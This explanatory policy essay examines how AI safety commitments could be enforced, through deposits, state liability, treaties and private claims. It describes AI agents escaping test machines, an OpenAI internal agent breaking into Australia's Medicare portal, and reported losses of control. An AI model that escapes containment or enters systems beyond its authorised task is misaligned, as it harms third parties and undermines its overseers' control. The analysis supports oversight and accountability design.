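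In April 2025, the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The bill still did not pass that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported in October that Fathom planned a revised version with a different legal protection. In the summaries of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the presumption appears in an early draft and later disappears.

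Governor Newsom signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an auditor's compliance with a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The developer can show the audit to the judge, but the victim can still argue that the developer was careless. The provision covers an audit whether or not the developer passed it, so a victim might want to introduce an unfavourable report. Consumer lawyers had told the committee in 2025 that courts could already consider compliance with good safety standards, so the law may add little to the arguments developers already had.

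Participation in SB 813 is voluntary, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. But the responsible state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for approving verifiers, so developers may wait another year before they can hire one.

Other states have been similarly cautious. Connecticut's HB 5222, recorded as Public Act 26-100 in UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026), creates a pilot with up to five approved verifiers. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) says its provisions are substantially similar to those in an earlier bill, SB 5. Under SB 5, according to the audit firm BABL AI, a developer could use verification as evidence in private suits over injury or property damage, but not in enforcement actions by the state.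 CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* reports a business association's objection that this was not a "true legal safe harbor". In Virginia, a law signed in April 2026 only orders a study of the idea, according to Fathom (2026).

A bill introduced in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 628*, would go much further. Courts would presume that the developer or user of a verified AI product was not liable for the kinds of harm the verifier had checked for. To overcome the presumption, a victim would need "clear and convincing" evidence that the defendant had committed one of several kinds of misconduct, such as breaking a promise made to the verifier, and that the misconduct had caused the injury. The bill thus ties protection to compliance, but the standard of proof is high. In the earlier example of the missing filter, the 60% chance that the breach caused the freight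 company's loss would probably not be enough.

Ohio already has a milder scheme for data breaches. A 2018 law lets a business defend itself against certain tort claims by showing that it followed a recognised cybersecurity standard. The business must prove this in court, and a certificate alone is not enough. An AI statute could copy that rule and require the developer to contribute to a victims' fund before claiming the defence. The freight company could then seek compensation from the fund if it lost its lawsuit.

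### Releasing or forfeiting a deposit

The coal mining law has a useful procedure for returning a bond in stages. The company applies to the regulator and advertises its application in a local newspaper. The regulator inspects the land within 30 days, weather permitting, and people whose interests are at stake can object or ask for a hearing. The company gets back up to 60% of the bond after it has refilled and reshaped the land, and more after plants have grown. It gets the rest after several more years, because new plants may die.

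A breach of an AI commitment may also take a long time to appear. The clause for outsiders could borrow the staged release and add:

> Before each year of testing, Developer Inc. will place the deposit with an independent trustee. The fund will choose the inspector and pay the inspector a fixed fee. The inspector will visit without warning at least four times a year and may examine the test machines, inspection records, network logs and outsiders' reports. Within 60 days after the year ends, the inspector will publish a finding that Developer Inc. kept its duty, broke it or withheld the evidence needed to decide. If Developer Inc. kept its duty, the trustee will return three-quarters of the deposit within 30 days and the rest after two years. Otherwise, the trustee will pay the fund the share listed in Annex C. Developer Inc. or an affected outsider may challenge the finding within 30 days.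 The arbitrators will decide within 90 days, and the trustee will hold the disputed money until they do.

Annex C might set the forfeited share at 1% for an unsigned record and 100% for an open connection during a hacking test. After any forfeiture, the developer should have to refill the deposit within 30 days. Otherwise, a developer that forfeited its whole deposit would have nothing left to lose for the rest of the year. Keeping a quarter of each deposit for two years, the same period for which developers would have to keep their logs, would eventually increase the total amount tied up by about half.

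If the inspector misses the deadline, the trustee should hold the money while the fund appoints a replacement, and the fund should compensate the developer for the delay. If the money were released automatically, a developer could gain by obstructing the inspector, while automatic forfeiture would punish the developer for someone else's mistake.

Appeals can reduce the necessary deposit. If arbitrators corrected four out of five wrong findings, q would fall from 0.05 to 0.01 and the deposit from $2.1 billion to about $1.7 billion, as long as they rarely overturned correct ones. A very strict standard of proof could increase it. If the standard reduced q to 0.01 but also reduced p to 0.18, because more guilty developers escaped, the deposit would need to be about $2.5 billion. The arbitrators should therefore require more-likely-than-not proof and give the developer a full chance to answer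 the evidence.

Forfeited money should go first to victims of the breach whom the fund hasn't paid in full, and then into a reserve for larger disasters. It shouldn't go to the inspector, who would then have a reason to find breaches. It also shouldn't reduce other developers' contributions, because they would then gain from a finding against a rival. If a forfeiture of $1.7 billion reduced four competitors' contributions equally, each would save $425 million. An employee who reported the breach could receive a share, but the contract should cap it so that nobody profits from waiting for a small breach to become a large one.

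### Instalments in the Lockerbie settlement

Libya's settlement over the Lockerbie bombing shows what can happen to victims when others control the conditions for payment. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. In August 2003, Libya accepted responsibility for its officials' actions and placed $2.7 billion in escrow, to be held by a neutral party until agreed conditions were met. Each victim's family could receive up to $10 million.

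| Instalment per victim | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | The United Nations lifted its sanctions on Libya | Sanctions ended in September 2003 and the families were paid |
| $4 million | The United States lifted its own sanctions | Most ended in September 2004 and the families were paid |
| $2 million | The United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism | Removal came in 2006, after the deadline, and the families were paid in 2008 under a new agreement |

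The original deal gave the United States eight months to meet its two conditions, and the parties extended the deadline. When the last extension ran out with Libya still on the list, Libya took back the remaining money, about $540 million. The families, who had not caused the delay, had to wait for a wider agreement between the two governments.

The escrow account worked well while it lasted, because the families did not have to trust Libya to send each instalment. But the conditions rewarded Libya with the end of sanctions and left the families dependent on decisions by the United Nations and the US government. They also gave the families a financial interest in better treatment for the government they held responsible, which some relatives found offensive. A similar deal might pay the freight company $800,000 only when a regulator allowed the developer to resume testing, which would give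 the company a reason to support testing before it was safe. If a settlement uses instalments, any money left at the deadline should go to the victims rather than return to the developer.

### How conditional payments fail

A certifier that depends on a developer for business has a reason to be lenient. Under the text of SB 813 in GovBuddy, a company may pay its verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The verifier may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that competing certifiers could lower their standards to attract clients. It also noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, considered itself one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as a certifier.

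Ball proposes letting the government cancel a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the legal protection of all its clients. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. This might work with ten certifiers of similar size. But if one certifier covered four of the five leading developers, officials might hesitate to cancel its licence over one developer's breach, since that would remove protection from most of the industry.

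Having someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditor has worked better in practice. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India, where each factory normally hired and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI safety is harder to measure than factory pollution, but there is no obvious reason why an auditor hired by an AI developer would face less pressure to report favorably.

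Developers can also meet a target without serving its purpose. The head of security could sign the inspection record every morning without looking at the machine, or engineers could unplug the network cable and leave the wireless connection on. Volkswagen similarly installed software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the test. The inspector should therefore check the signatures and also try to reach the internet from the test machine. The contract should state the purpose of the rule, so that arbitrators can treat a wireless connection as a breach even if the rule mentions only cables.

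Paying people to avoid harm can encourage them to threaten it. In 2007, Ecuador asked other countries for $3.6 billion over time to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground. It had received only about $13 million by 2013, when it abandoned the plan and allowed drilling. Ecuador had a real choice about whether to drill, but a developer could announce a reckless training run mainly to be paid for cancelling it. In a related problem, a United Nations carbon-credit scheme paid refrigerant factories so much to destroy a waste gas, HFC-23, that some appeared to produce more of it to earn credits. The European Union stopped accepting those credits in 2013.

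A payment for pausing should therefore go to every developer that can prove it was already able to carry out the activity, at a rate set before anyone announces plans. Even then, a government that paid five developers $1.6 billion each would spend $8 billion, and a developer that had already paused voluntarily might feel cheated if it received nothing. Making a dangerous activity illegal would usually be better than paying companies not to do it. Payment makes more sense for a short pause that benefits everybody but would be costly for a company that paused alone, for example while researchers investigate a newly discovered danger.

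### Whether victims should depend on a finding of breach

The deposit doesn't help the freight company if the inspector finds no breach. There might have been none, because the agent escaped from a properly disconnected machine, or an engineer might have left the connection open and deleted the evidence. If inspectors discover only 25% of breaches and compensation depends on a finding, a victim of a breach who loses $2 million would receive $500,000 on average.

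There are still good arguments for requiring a breach before the fund pays. A fund that pays for every accident costs more, and a careful developer may object to paying for harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented. Victims may also work harder to expose broken promises if their compensation depends on doing so. But the freight company would struggle to investigate a developer's laboratory. It would have to wait for an inspection, an appeal and perhaps another investigation while its booking system remained broken.

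The victim's basic payment should therefore depend on the loss and on evidence that an AI agent caused it, not on whether a developer breached its commitments. If a developer is found in breach, it should bear the cost of the payment and lose its deposit. Otherwise, all the contributors should share the cost.

A finding of noncompliance could still increase what a victim receives. The fund might exclude some losses, such as profits lost after the first 90 days, or pay only part of each claim when money is short. Forfeited deposits could cover what the fund doesn't pay.

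## Enforcement by one state against another

Suppose the freight company is Canadian and the developer ran its hacking test in the United States. If the company cannot get money from a fund or a lawsuit, it might ask the Canadian government to raise the matter with the US government. This would be state-to-state enforcement, in which one government acts against another for breach of an international obligation. Canada would control the claim, including whether to pursue it.

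### From an obligation to countermeasures

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but governments and international courts treat most of them as existing law.

Canada would first have to identify an international obligation that the United States owed it. A developer's safety framework, SB 53 and the White House Accord would not qualify, because none of them is a promise from one state to another. Under Article 2, Canada would then have to show that some conduct was attributable to the United States and breached the obligation.

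Next, Canada would notify the United States of its claim. If the claim was for the freight company's loss, the company would generally have to try the American courts first, if they offered an effective remedy. A successful claim would oblige the United States to end any continuing breach and make full reparation. Compensation covers proven lost profits as well as repairs, so Canada could recover the whole $2 million.

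If the United States refused, Canada could take countermeasures, which means temporarily not performing one of its own obligations to the United States, such as a promise to keep certain tariffs low. Canada would have to offer negotiations first, except in urgent cases, and restore the low tariffs once the United States complied. Countermeasures may not involve force and must be proportionate to the injury. Tariffs costing American exporters $200 million a year would be hard to justify over a $2 million loss.

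Canada might prefer a judgment to a trade dispute, but the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, so Canada would need a treaty that gave the court jurisdiction over this kind of dispute.

### Why a developer's act is not normally its government's act

Officials' conduct counts as the state's, even if they exceed their authority. A private company's conduct counts only in special cases, for example if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) cites a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States over the contras, an armed group the United States had supported. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support but not for everything the contras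 did, because general dependence and support were not enough to attribute the group's conduct to the United States.

By the same reasoning, the American government does not become responsible for a hacking test just because it buys the developer's models. But if a defence ministry ran the test itself, an engineer there would be acting for the state even if he left the connection open against orders.

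Canada's better argument would be that the United States failed to exercise due diligence, meaning reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. Attribution is easier here because the conduct at issue is the government's own failure to act. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters killed more than 40 British sailors. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, so Britain did not have to prove that Albania had laid them. The court also let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the territory where direct evidence would be found.

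Canada would similarly have to show that American officials knew, or should have known, about the danger and had reasonable means to reduce it. For any later incident, the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's reports to California of more than 80 losses of control would help prove that they knew. The reports to California are relevant because state officials count as organs of the United States. Since due diligence requires an effort rather than a guarantee that no agent will ever escape, the American government could reply that it had acted reasonably, for instance by negotiating the White House Accord.

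The argument has two weaknesses. First, governments disagree about whether this duty is binding for harm done through computer networks, and a 2015 United Nations report treated it as a voluntary norm. Second, under Article 14 of the Commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens, so Canada might have no claim while the test machine was online but had caused no harm. A treaty could fix the second weakness by requiring each government to inspect test machines, since a missed inspection would then be a breach in itself.

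### Trail Smelter and Cosmos 954

In the 1920s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. A joint commission recommended paying $350,000 for damage through 1931. Canada agreed to this in a 1935 treaty, which also sent the rest of the dispute to a tribunal. The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest, for later damage, and in 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000, less than 4% of the claim.

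The tribunal's final decision, in 1941, did more to protect the farmers from future damage. It held that a state may not let anyone use its territory to cause serious damage by fumes in another state, if the damage is proved by clear and convincing evidence. It also limited the smelter's emissions and required instruments to measure them. An AI tribunal could likewise require that test machines be disconnected and network logs kept. But Canada had consented to the arbitration, and the United States had pursued the complaint for 14 years.

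In 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The search and clean-up cost about C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6 million of this from the Soviet Union, which agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million.

Canada could rely on the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which makes a launching state liable for damage on the ground without proof of carelessness. The rule covers private launches too, so a government can't avoid liability by showing that a company owned the satellite. The victim doesn't have to go to court in the launching state first. If the two governments can't settle within a year, either can demand a three-member commission, but its decision binds them only if both have agreed that it will. An AI treaty with the same rule would make the United States liable for the freight company's $2 million without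 any inquiry into what US officials knew.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold for SB 53's main duties. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the monitoring.

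Under Article XI, any party may complain about another. The accused party must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not resolve the matter, the complaining party can ask the Council to help adjudicate and request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The host country must open the site within 24 hours of the Council calling for the inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up AI chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

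This is much faster than ordinary diplomacy, but Article XI sets no deadline for the Council's decision. Inspections are the agreement's strongest tool for gathering evidence, but they need consensus on the Council. The United States and China, the countries for which the agreement would matter most, could therefore each block inspections of their own data centres.

Article XII allows protective actions ranging from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres. A country may take them when it has credible evidence that somebody is building superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. It should normally try trade restrictions, sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council first. It must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. The Council reviews the action, but the country need not wait for permission. The other parties agree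 not to retaliate against a measured action that meets the requirements.

Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, so self-defence may require pre-emptive action. They also argue that a clear threat deters violations better than a vague one. But the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a large training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The parties also cannot waive the rights of a country that has not joined the agreement. A mistaken strike could also start the kind of war the agreement is meant to help prevent.

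The freight company would receive no compensation under either article. The break-in might not even violate the agreement, which mainly limits training and research. If the developer had used 5 × 10^24 operations to train the model, Canada could complain about the size of the training run, whatever the model did afterwards.

### How verification would supply the evidence

The draft relies on large training runs needing thousands of expensive chips. Countries would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) and place it in a monitored facility. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster would be of limited use.

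A large cluster leaves much less time. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 operations in under three hours, long before the accused country would have to acknowledge a complaint. A run a thousand times larger would take almost four months. The complaint procedure might stop the larger run, but inspectors could stop the smaller one only if they were already monitoring the chips.

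Governments would add satellite images and other intelligence, and the parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The United States and China would each keep an independent verification effort, with access to everything the technical body collected. This evidence could show that a data centre had trained too large a model, but investigators would usually still need the developer's logs to establish whose agent entered the freight company's servers.

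### Trade restrictions as the sanction

The United States and China could also use trade to enforce a pacing agreement, which would limit how quickly their developers built more capable models. If each government judged violations for itself, either could withhold chips or minerals or raise tariffs as soon as its officials had drafted an order. It might not need a legal justification, because international law allows unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as refusing to sell chips that no treaty requires a country to sell.

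China and the United States already use these tools in their dispute over technology. In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and other minerals used in semiconductors, which was widely seen as retaliation for American limits on chip technology. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China has now suspended the ban until 27 January 2027, shortly after the current trade truce expires on 10 January. The American government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on 16 November and announced plans for a 20% tariff on China later that month. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures over the latest chip restrictions.

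Such measures hurt enough to get a government's attention, but they would be a poor signal about AI safety. The planned tariff, for example, concerns excess manufacturing capacity, not AI. If both governments were already restricting trade for other reasons, neither could easily tell which restriction would end if it slowed a training run. Such measures also hurt businesses that have no part in the dispute. When the World Trade Organization allowed the United States to retaliate against European banana rules in 1999, American officials put 100% duties on goods such as handbags and bed linen.

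A better design would link one benefit to one duty. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. If the cuts averaged ten percentage points (an invented figure), they would be worth up to $3 billion a year to each side's exporters. A pacing agreement could suspend the cuts for 90 days after an independent panel found a violation and restore them once the training run stopped. But losing $3 billion would hardly deter a government that expected a decisive military advantage from a better model.

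### Where the US-China dialogue and existing treaties stand

China and the United States have agreed to hold talks on AI but have not agreed to any limits. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to meet again in November and to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next meeting, but press reports up to the end of November do not confirm that it took place.

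US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't specify who will staff the incident channel or what must happen after an alert. A warning could still help the freight company protect its servers if the government that received it passed it on.

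After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes a treaty with an outside enforcer unlikely for now.

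The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty, but its enforcement is weak. Its parties must provide effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights, and must report on their progress within two years of joining. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and the convention contains no sanctions. It excludes national security and most research done before a system's release. The first signatories included the United States but not China.

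| Mechanism | Who may complain | How fast | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| General law of state responsibility | The injured state; sometimes others, to stop the breach | No fixed time | Reparation, or countermeasures |
| Space Liability Convention | The state that suffered the damage | One year to negotiate, then a commission | Compensation |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | Any party | Five days for clarification; no deadline for a decision | Loss of chips, sanctions or protective actions |
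| Trade restrictions | Either government, for itself | As fast as officials can act | Lost sales and higher tariffs |
| US-China dialogue | Either government may send an alert | "Prompt" warnings expected, with no published deadline | Nothing specified |
| Council of Europe convention | Any party | No fixed time | Negotiation |

### What governments can achieve and what victims receive

State-to-state enforcement is most valuable against projects that private claimants can hardly reach. If a foreign army trained the agent that damaged the booking system, the army would probably be immune from the freight company's lawsuit. Canada could still protest, gather intelligence and impose sanctions. Governments can also act before there is a victim. Under Article 48 of the Commission's articles, a state that has suffered no injury may demand an end to a breach if the obligation breached protects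 a collective interest. A treaty against dangerous training runs would create such an obligation.

States also have more bargaining power than any company. United Nations and American sanctions helped persuade Libya to offer $2.7 billion to the Lockerbie families. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the UN Security Council took a share of Iraq's oil revenue and paid $52.4 billion to victims over three decades. But Iraq had lost a war, and nobody could treat the United States or China that way.

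In more ordinary cases, a government may not complain. International law does not generally oblige Canada to take up the freight company's claim, and Canada might drop it in return for a better deal on timber. If Canada waived the claim, it could not revive it. A small country might also stay silent for fear of losing access to American models. Even a large public loss, such as the intrusion into an Australian health database alleged in the nonprofits' complaint, leads to an international claim only if ministers decide the claim is worth the strain on diplomatic relations.

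Winning a case does not guarantee payment either. The International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 in 1949, but the two governments did not settle the debt until the 1990s. Any money paid belongs to the government. In 2006, the International Law Commission recommended that governments pass it on to the injured person, after reasonable deductions, but did not make this a firm duty.

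A treaty could give victims more security with a clause such as:

> Each party is liable for damage that an AI model causes abroad if a developer was testing the model on that party's territory. The party will pay an approved claim within 90 days and may recover the money from the developer. A government that receives compensation for a victim will pass it on within 30 days.

The freight company would then depend less on Canada's persistence, and the American government would have a financial reason to inspect test machines. But it would be hard to get the United States to sign, because it hosts most of the leading developers and so would expect to pay far more under such a clause than it received. Canada would have to offer something in return, or wait until an agent tested in another country had damaged American companies.

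## Private claims across borders compared with enforcement between states

The Canadian freight company can bring a claim without waiting for its government. It could sue the developer in California, or sue in Canada and ask a California court to enforce the judgment. If an agreement gave it the right, it could go to arbitration. It could also file a claim with an international claims body, if states had created one for AI.

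### Lawsuits, foreign judgments and arbitration

The main advantage of suing in California is that the developer's engineers and logs are there, and each side can demand the other's documents. The main procedural risk is *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a judge dismiss a case that another country's courts could hear more conveniently. The developer would probably try this argument because the damaged servers and the witnesses to the damage are in Canada. But the open internet connection was in California, which gives the judge a good reason to keep the case. The judge might still apply Canadian law because the damage happened in Canada. The freight company could then lose the benefit of AB 316, the California statute that stops developers from blaming the harm on an agent's autonomy.

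A Canadian court would be more convenient for the freight company, but it can't seize a bank account in California. If the developer has no assets in Canada, the company must ask a Californian court to recognise the judgment. California generally enforces a final foreign judgment for money unless, for instance, the foreign court had no power over the defendant or the procedure was unfair. Its recognition statute does not cover fines or orders to stop an activity. The company could therefore collect its $2 million, but a Canadian order to disconnect the test machine would have little force in California.

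The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 makes recognition of court judgments more predictable between its members. The United States signed it in 2022, but a signature alone does not bind American courts. The convention also excludes privacy claims.

A federal statute lets American judges order a company to produce documents for use in a foreign court, so the freight company could sue in Canada and still ask a California court for the test logs. In *ZF Automotive v. Luxshare* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the statute does not cover private arbitration abroad.

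Private claims across borders can go badly, as a long dispute over oil pollution in Ecuador shows. Residents of the Amazon sued Texaco in New York in 1993, and American judges sent the case to Ecuador. Ecuador's courts ordered Chevron, which had bought Texaco, to pay $9.5 billion. In 2014, an American judge found that the residents' lawyer had obtained the judgment by fraud, and barred him from enforcing it in the United States. An investment tribunal later ruled that Ecuador had broken its treaty with the United States and told it to block enforcement of the judgment. Given the finding of fraud, this may have been the right outcome for Chevron, but 25 years after the first lawsuit no court had collected the money for the residents.

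Arbitration avoids some of these problems. Under the New York Convention of 1958, more than 170 countries have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with few grounds for refusal. But the freight company can't force the developer into arbitration without an agreement that covers its claim, such as the clause for outsiders proposed earlier. That clause would also require the developer to hand over test records, which would matter a great deal because arbitrators have much weaker powers than an American court to compel evidence.

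### Two bodies that states created for private claims

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal grew out of the hostage crisis. In January 1981, Iran released 52 American hostages, and the United States agreed to release Iranian assets it had frozen. Many American companies were then suing Iran in American courts over seized property and unpaid contracts. The US government ended those lawsuits and sent the claims to the tribunal in The Hague. Companies and people with claims of at least $250,000 argued their own cases, while governments presented smaller claims.

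The two governments put $1 billion of Iran's money into a security account to pay awards to Americans, so winning claimants did not have to find and seize Iranian assets around the world. Iran promised to restore the balance to at least $500 million whenever it fell below that amount. American claimants won more than $2.5 billion in total, so the original deposit alone would not have been enough.

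Iran replenished the account for about a decade, but the balance fell below the minimum in late 1992 and Iran did not restore it. The tribunal ruled in 2000 that Iran was breaking its promise, but most of the American claimants had collected by then. The two governments' claims against each other were still before the tribunal four decades after it opened.

The United Nations Compensation Commission, which paid victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, was built for many more people. It received about 2.7 million claims totaling $352.5 billion. It awarded $52.4 billion, about 15% of the amount claimed, to roughly 1.5 million claimants, and made its last payment in 2022. The Security Council had already declared Iraq liable, so claimants had to prove only their losses and a direct link to the invasion.

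About 920,000 of the claims came from people who had fled Iraq or Kuwait. The commission paid them fixed sums of between $2,500 and $8,000 if they gave simple proof that they had left. It also paid individuals before companies and governments. Governments filed nearly all the claims, but they had to pass the money on, report what they had paid and return anything they could not distribute.

An AI claims body could use the same methods. If an AI agent copied the medical records of a million people in 20 countries, fixed payments of $200 each would compensate them for $200 million in total, without a million separate trials. Getting the money would be harder. The United States controlled Iran's frozen assets and the Security Council controlled Iraq's oil revenue, but no government holds a similar pool of AI developers' money. Governments control whether a developer can sell in their markets,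 however, which could give them enough leverage to demand a deposit.

### Why investors can sue and exporters usually can't

Governments already let private parties enforce some international promises but not others. Most investment treaties let a foreign investor claim damages from a government that breaks them. Under most trade agreements, including those of the World Trade Organization, an exporter hurt by an illegal tariff has to persuade its own government to act. Sykes (2005), in *Public versus Private Enforcement of International Economic Law*, attributes the difference to whom a government needs to convince when it makes each kind of promise.

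Once foreign investors have built a factory, the host country could seize or overtax it. Investors know this, so they demand a higher return or stay away. In a hypothetical case, if the risk adds two percentage points to the annual return they require on a $1 billion factory, they will want an extra $20 million a year. Giving investors a right to damages makes the country's promise not to seize or overtax the factory more believable, and so lowers the return they demand. A right held only by the investors' government would reassure them less, because the government might drop the case for diplomatic reasons.

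Sykes argues that governments in a trade agreement mainly need to convince each other. Each cuts its tariffs in return for access to the other's market, and responds to its own exporters because they have political influence. Officials can pursue the breaches that matter and ignore those not worth a dispute. If every exporter could sue, some would bring cases that both governments would rather leave alone.

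This theory only partly fits AI safety commitments. A developer selling to a bank is like a country seeking investment. The bank may pay less, or refuse to sign, if it can't enforce the developer's promise. The freight company buys nothing from the developer, so the developer gains little by giving it the same right. Developers will therefore probably offer enforceable promises to customers before outsiders, unless a government or an insurer requires otherwise.

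The theory assumes that in trade, governments will represent the people who are hurt, which is also only partly true of AI. A freight company with a $2 million loss probably can't get a minister's attention the way a steel industry with 50,000 workers can. A government does have a direct interest in responding if the agent enters its own computers.

Retaliation is also harder with AI than with trade. A country that loses access to a market can close its own market to the same value of goods. If an American developer's careless hacking test harmed people in Canada, Canada couldn't withdraw a matching benefit from American developers, because it has given them none. It could raise tariffs, but those would mostly hurt other businesses. The difficulty of retaliating is a good reason to let victims claim compensation.

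Private claims suit losses that money can repair, such as a destroyed factory or a corrupted database. Money can't undo a catastrophe, so public powers are better suited to dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. In trade and investment agreements, governments make the promises, and private parties can sue a government only with its consent. Victims of an AI developer have an advantage because the developer is a private company, which they can sue in an ordinary court without a treaty.

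### Investor rights as a weapon against safety rules

Giving private parties international rights can also help developers challenge regulation. In investor-state arbitration, a foreign company claims damages from a government under an investment treaty. Arbitrators rarely order a government to repeal a law, but a large enough award, or the threat of one, may lead it to do so.

In 2011, the tobacco company Philip Morris used an investment treaty between Australia and Hong Kong to challenge Australia's law requiring plain cigarette packets. The arbitrators dismissed the case in 2015 because Philip Morris had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company when it could already foresee the dispute. Australia still had to pay about half of its legal costs, roughly A$12 million.

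An AI developer could try something similar. OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Suppose an Australian regulator suspended a developer's newest model for six months, and the developer's data centre lost A$300 million. If an investment treaty covered the data centre, the developer might claim that amount from Australia. People whose systems the model had damaged would have no similar claim against the developer.

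The trade agreement between the United States and Australia does not give investors a general right to arbitration. But Australia has accepted investor arbitration in other treaties, including its agreement with Singapore and the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries. A developer that owned its Australian data centre through a subsidiary with a real business in Singapore might be able to bring a claim. It would need this structure in place before a dispute was foreseeable, or it would risk having its claim dismissed, as Philip Morris did.

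Several treaty exclusions could protect safety rules. Under the CPTPP, fair and equal rules that protect public health or safety count as indirect expropriation only "in rare circumstances". The agreement also has an exception for essential security interests. These provisions would help Australia, but a developer could still argue about what is rare or essential, or claim that the regulator had treated it unfairly. The CPTPP's tobacco provision is clearer because it lets a government refuse arbitration over tobacco control measures. A treaty could use the same approach for AI safety, but should protect only rules that apply equally to domestic and foreign developers. Otherwise, a government could call a rule a safety measure when its real aim was to help a local company.

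### The Medicare portal

The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 is a useful test because the victim was a foreign government and the developer admits what happened. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

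According to OpenAI's email to the government, the agent got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregated data on health care use (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). However, Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among the items the agent retrieved. The server's logs and OpenAI's transcripts would be the best evidence of whether it retrieved any.

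OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed it about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office first heard about the incident nine days after the email. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, about a week before OpenAI formally notified the government, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

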